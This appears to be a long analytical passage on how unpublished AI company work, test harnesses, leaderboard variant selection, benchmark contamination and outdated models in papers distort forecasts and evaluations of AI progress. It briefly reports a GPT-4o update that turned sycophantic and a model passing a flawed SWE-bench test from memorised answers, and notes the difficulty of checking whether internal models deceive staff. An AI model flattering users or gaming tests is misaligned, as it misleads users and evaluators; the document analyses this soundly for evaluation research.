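The wording of a forecasting question can change its answer by months. OpenAI released o3 almost four months after announcing it, and during that time a question about an "announced" model would have had a different answer from one about an "available" model. Counting announcements puts the answer closer to the date when the technology existed, but it means trusting results that nobody outside the company can check.

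### When missing work makes AI look too advanced

Companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. Suppose ten companies try a new training method and it works for two. Those two announce it, and the other eight say nothing. Someone who counts announcements would think the method works every time, when it works one time in five.

The number of attempts matters for single results as well. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts don't show how often its unreleased model fails. The model is very reliable if it tried 1,000 problems, but if it tried 100,000, it would probably fail to solve a customer's one problem.

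People can also become too pessimistic when the reason for a failure stays hidden. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as a big disaster because it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Outsiders could see the disappointing product, but not the experiments that might have shown whether larger models had reached a limit or OpenAI had used the wrong recipe.

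Papers about applied AI can also make adoption look easier than it is. Suppose a team publishes a paper on a system that reads X-rays from one hospital with 95% accuracy. A second hospital tries it, finds that its older scanners confuse the system, and drops the project. A third spends a year connecting the system to its patient records. Neither hospital's experience is interesting enough to publish, so readers learn that the system reads X-rays well but not that hospitals struggle to use it. A forecast based on such papers will probably predict adoption too early.

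### What companies report about their own research

Since 2026, the largest companies have published some figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so people need direct evidence from inside the companies. This is right, but it lets the companies choose which evidence to publish.

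In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for work AI does without any human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

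To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation, so Anthropic's product assessed its own contribution. According to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic said that other laboratories could reproduce the index and have a third party validate it.

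The jump from 1% to 26% is also partly due to where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. A modest improvement would raise the index sharply if it moved Claude from doing slightly too little to count as leading to doing just enough on many tasks at once.

Even a perfect index wouldn't show how much faster research is going, because the same percentages can fit different speed-ups. Suppose the published percentages were shares of the time that people would have spent without AI. If Claude made the 26% ten times faster and had no effect on anything else, the work would take 0.026 + 0.74 = 0.766 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.3. If it also made the next 64% twice as fast, the work would take 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.446 of the original time, a speed-up of 2.2.

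Staff surveys are worse evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster, for example, still has to wait for chips to run it. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) added that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

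OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they had many more chips to run them on.

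OpenAI's figures on whether agents succeed at real research tasks are more useful. OpenAI said success rates "generally increased" between January and July across several levels of difficulty, but the futurist and writer Ramez Naam read the same results as flat. Over the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

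Changes in the tasks researchers give agents could hide progress. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If three-quarters of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 70%. If researchers come to trust the agents and make half of the tasks hard, the rate falls to 60%, although the agents are no worse. OpenAI reduces this problem by grouping tasks by how long a person would need, but tasks in the same group can still get harder. Success rates could also overstate progress, since researchers may learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and agents may do worst on those tasks.

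OpenAI also sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks and found that high-level planning was a tiny part of it. However, OpenAI measured this by the amount of text, and an important decision can take only one sentence.

### Do experts underestimate progress because of secrecy?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmark results and their past rate of improvement are public. If release lags and growth were steady, an expert who knew nothing about internal models could still predict next year's scores by extending this year's trend. The finding therefore doesn't show that secrecy caused the underestimate.

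Secrecy could contribute to forecasts that are too low if progress inside companies had already sped up before this was visible in public models. But experts might also be too cautious about predicting rapid growth, or fail to allow for developers working hard on the tests that forecasters use. It would be useful to compare forecasts from experts inside and outside the companies on the same questions. If both groups were equally wrong, secrecy probably wouldn't be the main cause.

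METR's own experience comes closest to such a comparison. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. After seeing the internal data, METR estimated a factor of about 2. This suggests that internal data can change well-informed people's minds, but the example involves only a few people and concerns the speed of research at one company.

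### How much weight should hidden progress get?

Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report, including the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that the acceleration is visible only if you count internal models. He also argued that companies can do far more than their customers with the same model because they run it with much more computing power.

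Benjamin Todd reached a much more dramatic forecast from internal evidence than from public evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he relied mainly on public signs such as benchmarks, revenue and the price of computing, and thought that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. He later extended the trend in Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. I would give that forecast less weight than METR's estimate because it extends a short, steep rise in an index that Claude graded.

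Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but doesn't think people needed METR to predict it. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and anyone who believed them could have changed their forecast then. But companies benefit when people think their technology is advancing quickly, so it was reasonable to want an outside check.

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam uses the available data to reach the opposite conclusion. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but he was writing in September, before METR published its findings. Those findings affect his argument about diminishing returns less, because research can speed up for a while and still get harder. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it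 wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that we need better data.

Noahpinion notes that anyone using METR's report has to guess how far to believe it, because so much of the data is private. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* had already said in January 2026 that evidence on automated AI research in general depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

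For most forecasts, the current lead of companies' internal models over public ones matters less than whether internal progress has sped up. Suppose the best public model scores 160, the best internal one scores 165, and a forecaster wants to know when a company will reach 190. If the forecaster ignores the hidden lead and assumes progress of 15 points a year, the estimate is two years. Including the lead shortens it to 20 months. But if internal progress has doubled to 30 points a year, the estimate falls to 10 months.

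## How does missing work distort evaluations of AI systems?

Many forecasts rely on test scores, each of which measures one version of a model in one setup. Customers use the model inside a product, with software, instructions and filters that the company keeps changing. Companies publish little of their work on those parts, so a reader can know a model's exact score and still misjudge the product. The resulting errors make AI look better than it is in some cases and worse in others.

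### The tested model and the product

A chatbot's answers depend on its model's weights and on the harness, filters and hidden instructions that the company adds. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of these additions may be missing when another business builds on the same model through its API (the interface that lets outside software use it). The results of a safety test of ChatGPT may therefore not apply to a shop's chatbot that runs on the same model.

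A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) points out that "GPT-4" covered several versions that behaved quite differently. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June 2023 version. A reviewer who pools studies of "GPT-4" may be averaging the results of different models.

Small differences in setup can add up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an illustration in which nine settings each lower a model's performance by 5%. If the losses multiply, the model shows only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what it can do. Real settings interact, and one good choice can make up for a bad one, so 63% isn't an estimate for any actual test.

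### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer actions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave it two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The same model played the same games with two different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

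| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in OpenAI's. The harness mattered more than the effort setting, since Astra did better in OpenAI's harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard one with maximum effort. The 99.9% run in OpenAI's harness also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

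Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why memory matters so much in these games. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see a record of recent moves, but it had to work out the game again each time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%.

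OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation. OpenAI documents the settings for developers, but an outside researcher could still have used a simple harness, accurately reported 13.3%, and concluded that the model was bad at learning new games.

The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all of them are tested through the same interface. The 99.9% figure better indicates what a developer could achieve with OpenAI's software. Neither measures ChatGPT, which has other tools and instructions, and ARC Prize warns that its games are much simpler than the real world.

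Many news reports soon compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done the same. Of the 92-point difference, about 55 points remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from switching harnesses.

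### Picking the best of 27

Companies can also choose which of their attempts the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, visitors read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the time.

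Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. A company could keep its best variant and never publish the scores of the others.

Publishing only the highest rating inflates it even if all 27 variants are equally good. Each rating is partly luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If the luck follows a bell curve, any one variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true level, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 46%. On average, the top scorer of 27 is rated 2.0 standard deviations too high, compared with 0.56 for the top scorer of two and 1.54 for the top scorer of ten.

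In rating points, the gain from luck is fairly small. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a model's rating is about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 27 equally good models gains about 12 points by luck. That would make it look able to win 52% of its contests against an equal opponent instead of 50%. But many models have nearly the same rating, so a few points can change their order. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

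The two sides disagree about how large the effect is. The summary of Singh and colleagues' paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, though the main text gives 50 points from 20. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough method above gives 2.25 × 6, or about 14 points, so LMArena's figure looks reasonable if the gain comes only from luck.

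Real variants also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, which received ratings 38 points apart. LMArena argues that helping a company find its best version is good, and some of those 38 points may well reflect a real improvement, though perhaps only at pleasing Arena's voters. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own site.

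LMArena also pointed out that luck fades as new people vote. If the site pools all the votes, the remaining error is

initial error × early votes ÷ all votes

If luck adds 12 points to a model's score over its first 3,000 votes, that gain shrinks to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000 new votes. By then, launch-day coverage has already reported the higher score.

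The rules have since changed. Arena (2026), as the site is now called, marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. A company that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Critics had accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version. But companies may still test many variants in private, and Arena still gives the results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The new rules remove most of the advantage of picking a variant that scored well by luck, but the public still can't tell how many variants a company tried.

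### When a model has seen the questions

A test measures skill only if the model hasn't already seen the answers. If a model solves a share p of new problems and a share m of those it saw in training, and it has seen a share c of the test, its score is

score = c × m + (1 − c) × p

A model that solves 60% of new problems and 95% of familiar ones scores 74% on a test if 40% of the problems were in its training data. An outsider who knew which ones could exclude them and recover the 60% figure. Most companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in the model's answers.

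OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) showed how bad this problem had become. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from public Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the unrepaired code, and automatic tests check its solution. The original repairs are public online, and companies train models on such code.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test's problems. All three reproduced exact details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did this for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen parts of the test, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

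The benchmark also contained flawed problems. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to different bugs. The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems, but the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the full set. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

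A model can pass even a flawed test by using what it remembers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The test for one of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't ask for. Outsiders would have seen only a correct answer, but OpenAI's staff read the model's private reasoning, in which it recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this setting.

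The flawed tests lower scores and memorisation raises them, so nobody can correct old results by subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. Testers can prevent memorisation by keeping their questions private, but then outsiders can't check the questions for faults and have to trust the tester instead of the company.

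### How old are the models in academic papers?

Private testing and memorised answers usually make models look too good. But academic papers often make AI look worse than it is, because researchers test old models and take a long time to publish.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records about language models in medicine. About half named a model whose release date the researchers could look up. At the start of 2023, the newest model in a study was on average four months old when the study came out. By the second quarter of 2026, the average age was 18 months.

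Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, used some of the oldest models. The newest model in the median trial was 21 months old, compared with three months in the median preprint. The choice of model seems to matter more here than the time that trials take. Of the trials, 62% had tested a family of models that its developer no longer updated, and among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other work. Only 22 trials fall into that second group, so slow research may still play a part.

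A much smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), found a median age of 395 days in journal articles and 56 days in preprints. It covered only 40 hand-picked records, so its exact figures are weak evidence, but the pattern is similar.

Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare the models tested in papers on medicine, law, coding, education and science with the best public model at the time of each test. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate of 15 points a year.

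This figure depends on guesswork because most papers don't give the date of their tests. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If a team actually tested its model a year earlier, when the best public models were weaker, this assumption makes its choice of model look worse than it was. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. But researchers who record dates may also be more careful to use recent models, so the true median for all papers could lie between the two figures.

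Even the lower figure suggests that papers are out of date more because of slow publishing and old models than because companies hide their newest ones. If a paper takes six months to come out and the best public models gain another 7 points in that time, the model it tested is about 11 points behind them on publication day. The evidence on release dates suggested that companies' internal models were only a few points ahead of public ones.

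Readers also tend to apply the results too widely, and the papers encourage this. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI" failed at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a cheap model from two years ago, without tools. The newest model might also fail, but the study didn't test it.

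### Behaviour after release

Some failures appear only when large numbers of people use a product. Strauss and colleagues looked for research on such failures in 9,439 generative AI papers by five large companies and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or copyright.

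Strauss and colleagues' paper presents the 4% as a share of all of the companies' AI papers, while one passage in their summary, AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), presents it as a share of the companies' safety research. The first would mean close to 100 papers, and the second about 15. The count also relies on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it could include a paper that tests a model on medical exam questions even if no patient ever used the system, and it could miss a relevant paper with unusual wording. The true share of research on products in use may therefore be lower than 4%, or somewhat higher.

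A low share of papers doesn't mean that companies ignore their users. They have conversation logs, incident reports and tests of new versions on real customers, and can use them all without publishing anything. Outsiders mostly have to rely on old chat collections, press reports and their own experiments.

Even so, companies can miss problems. In spring 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become sycophantic, agreeing with whatever they said. OpenAI had given more weight to positive trials with users than to the doubts of expert testers. It later admitted that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. A published paper might not have prevented this, but outside researchers with access to the user data could have looked for the problem.

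### What can outsiders check if a company never releases the model?

Outsiders can check some of an unreleased model's output, such as the proofs from OpenAI's mathematics model, but they can't see how often the model fails.

It is even harder to check that a model *doesn't* do something, such as deceive the staff who use it. An evaluator would need to choose the tests, run them on the version that staff use, and see the failures. METR came close to this level of access when it investigated the speed of research at Anthropic. If no outside evaluator has tested an internal model, outsiders can rely only on what the company says about it.

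### Can system cards replace papers?

Ioannidis complains that nobody can verify a company's claims without a scientific record. The usual reply is that journals are too slow. A system card comes out with the model, and METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test some models before release, as METR did with Claude Mythos Preview. A journal article published a year later would hardly help somebody decide whether the model was safe to release.

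The reply is right about speed, but a quick report can still leave out what a reader needs to check it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked in Astra's system card for OpenAI's internal hallucination test, which measures how often a model makes things up. According to The Next Web, they found "barely any details about the evaluation" and no mention of the number of questions.

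OpenAI first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2%, and later changed it back. Readers can't judge how precise either figure is without knowing how many questions the test had. A result of 4.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 6% if the test had 500 questions, and about 3.8% to 4.6% if it had 10,000.

Fortune compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that OpenAI had altered five results after publication, including some for rival models. Not all of the changes favoured Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, harness and grading are still changing. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure. A journal would normally require a correction notice, so Ioannidis has a point here.

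Tests by METR and AISI are stronger evidence than a company's own because the tester isn't selling the model. But the company decides what access to give, and may insist on reviewing the report. Outside testers also have to choose a harness, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a model's score can depend on that choice.

Journals, however, often fail to provide the record that Ioannidis wants. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version. Nobody can repeat the other half exactly, even if every referee approved them. Sending a system card to a journal would therefore achieve little unless the company also added the missing details.

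A company could report results both quickly and in detail by posting a preprint on the day of release with the exact model version, the harness, the number of questions and the scores of the variants it rejected. It could do this without revealing its training method, although describing the harness might still help a competitor.

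## What else can reveal unpublished work?

When companies publish nothing about their work, they still raise money, hire people, buy chips and sell products, and outsiders can learn something about that work from each of these.

| Source | What it can show | How late it arrives | Who can distort it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-exchange filings | Spending, revenue, known risks | Months, or never if the company stays private | The company, within the limits of the law | What the money taught anyone |
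| Patents | Methods and inventors | Usually 18 months after filing | The company, by choosing what to patent | Methods the company keeps secret |
| Job adverts and staff records | What skills a company wants and who joined | Days to months | Employers and staff, through vague descriptions | Whether the work succeeded |
| Chip sales | How much computing exists | Months | Sellers and resellers | What the chips are doing |
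| Satellite and power data | The size of a data centre and when it opened | Days to months | Owners, through misleading plans | Which company uses it, and for what |
| Product behaviour | What the released version does | Not until release | The company, through hidden settings | Unreleased models |
| Developer surveys | What people say they do | Months | Respondents and whoever writes the questions | The work of people who don't reply |
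| Leaks and whistleblowers | That a secret project or problem exists | Unpredictable | The source, the journalist or the company | The whole picture |

### Accounts, patents and people

Filings are fairly reliable because investors can sue a company that misleads them, but filings describe past activity. For example, when Z.ai revealed its computing costs in January 2026, the earliest spending was already 18 months old.

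Patents also reveal work slowly. If a company applies for one in November 2026, the patent office will normally publish the application in May 2028. At the recent rate of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models will have gained about 22 points by then. An American applicant who doesn't file abroad can keep the application secret until the office grants the patent. Researchers who move to industry patent more than they did before, but a patent doesn't show whether the company used the idea.

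Job adverts give earlier signs of unpublished work. A company that suddenly advertises for 20 people to build training tasks in biology is probably planning work in biology. But it may never fill the jobs, or it may hire 50 people through one advert. Staff profiles show who joined, though people on secret projects have good reason to describe their jobs vaguely.

Surveys can reach people who leave no other public trace, such as a bank's engineer who adapts a model for internal use, but the people who answer may be unusual. Suppose a survey goes to 10,000 programmers, 1,000 reply, and 600 of those say they train their own models. That is 60% of those who replied, but the true share among all 10,000 could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 96%.

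A customer can measure a model's speed, price and mistakes, and use these to guess how large it is or whether it has changed. These guesses can easily be wrong, since a company can cut its prices to win customers without making the model cheaper to run.

Leaks can reveal things that none of the other sources would, but they are usually incomplete, as the Mythos leak was. A whistleblower may know only one team's work or have a grievance that affects the account.

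### Counting chips and electricity

Large amounts of computing are hard to hide. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Analysts can therefore estimate the world's total AI computing power from a few companies' sales. The chapter puts the total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

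It is harder to find out who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five developers from financial filings, outside analysts' estimates, the developers' statements about electricity and Epoch AI's own study of data centres. The table gives its estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
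|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The ranges are widest for the laboratories inside Google and Meta. Both companies own huge numbers of chips, but outsiders don't know how each company divides them among its AI laboratories, its other products and, in Google's case, its cloud customers.

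The five best estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 36% of the world total if that total is also for the end of 2025. Others, including Chinese developers and ordinary firms, would then use most of the world's AI computing. Much of it presumably runs finished products rather than research.

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its electrical capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn power into computing, an analyst has to know how efficient the chips are:

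H100-equivalents = total power ÷ power per H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1,940 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023, including cooling and other equipment, and about 1,090 watts in 2025. OpenAI's power rose 9.5-fold in those two years, but its computing capacity rose about 17-fold because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Power figures alone would have understated the growth by nearly half.

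Satellite images can show a new data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whose models are inside or whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from other companies. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a SpaceX data centre could be running any of the three companies' models.

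### What a Soviet physicist learned from missing papers

An absence of papers can suggest that work is being kept secret. During the Second World War Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked for new foreign research on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and found none, although papers on the subject had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building a bomb. He wrote to scientists and officials about this in 1941 and 1942, and eventually to Stalin, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*.

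He was right that physicists were hiding their results. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to arrange this in early 1939. The plan collapsed in April, when a French team decided to publish. After war broke out in September, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists followed in mid-1940, without government involvement, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them.

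Flyorov's evidence was good because he knew the normal flow of papers. But he could infer from it only that a secret project probably existed. One withheld American result was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded the opposite and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Even if they had noticed that American papers were missing, they could still have made the same mistake.

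It is less clear whether Flyorov's letters started the Soviet bomb project, as is often said. Sergei Kaftanov, an official who received one, later recalled that they were an essential factor in the decision. But it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had also been reporting on foreign bomb research since the autumn of 1941, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). *Bomb Geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) also dates the first reports to 1941, soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June. The government did not order uranium research to resume until 28 September 1942, so Flyorov's warning was at most one of several.

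Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the spies' reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money on a dead end (History Today's *Radioactive Leak*). The missing papers could have eased this suspicion, because a foreign government would have had to silence many physicists in several countries to keep up such a trick.

Researchers also stop publishing for reasons other than secrecy, such as changing subjects, running out of money or waiting until they are sure of a result. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, spent the autumn of 1941 protecting ships from magnetic mines. A foreign physicist who noticed that Kurchatov had stopped publishing on uranium might have suspected a secret bomb project, when in fact the war had interrupted the research.

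Secrecy and accident can affect the same paper. In November 1940 the British physicist Patrick Blackett sent the Royal Society four papers on fission that were too sensitive to publish. He admitted in the covering letter, "I fear I forgot about them for some months" (The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007)).

How much we should infer from silence depends on how common the innocent explanations are:

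new odds of secret work = old odds × (chance of silence if there is secret work ÷ chance of silence if there isn't)

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that an AI company is secretly working on a new kind of memory for its models, and its researchers then stop publishing on the subject. If they would stop 90% of the time when there is a secret project and 30% of the time when there isn't, the chance of a secret project rises to 43%. If they would stop only 5% of the time when there isn't, it rises to 82%.

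A lack of papers from one AI company is weak evidence that it is withholding research, because many engineers never write papers and researchers often switch to product work. The evidence would be stronger if the specialists on one subject at several companies stopped publishing at the same time but kept their jobs.

### How much do companies choose to disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how transparent they are. Wan and colleagues found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

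The average fell partly because the test changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the researchers revised their criteria in 2025 for the first time. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below the average. The earlier rise was partly due to a change in procedure too. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published, but in 2024 they asked companies to fill in reports, and the companies made new information public for 16.6 of the 100 indicators on average.

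Companies that wrote their own transparency reports still seemed to score higher in 2025. Seven companies did so, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The top three scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, had all written their own, and none of the bottom three had. Some companies may therefore have lost points because they didn't make the effort, though companies with more to hide also have less reason to take part.

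Some of the decline is hard to explain away. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but gave no such figure in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's fell by 37 points, and OpenAI's fell by 14.

Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their compute, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

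A company earns a point for a clear policy on deleting users' data and a point for disclosing a fact about training compute, but only the second helps anyone understand how the company built its model. A score of 41 therefore doesn't mean that outsiders know 41% of what a company does.

Stanford HAI reports in its AI Index that companies and universities released 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of them (84%) without training code. Four had fully open training code, and the other 11 had restrictive licences or an unclear status. In 2020, the numbers of models with open and unreleased training code were about equal.

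Epoch AI's staff chose these models by hand because they were influential, highly cited or the best at something, so the list can't show how ordinary firms behave. It also changes as the staff add models. The chapter counts 50 American models for 2025, while its web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, counts 59.

The AI Index says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training time for several of their largest models. Epoch AI can sometimes still estimate the training compute from a company's chips or a model's design. Otherwise, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known.

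Estimating computing from test scores can mislead forecasters. Suppose a company finds a training method that gives the same performance with a third of the computing, and tells nobody. A forecaster who assumed the older method would overestimate the computing about threefold and miss the improvement in methods, which is what forecasters most want to measure.

### What the law makes companies disclose

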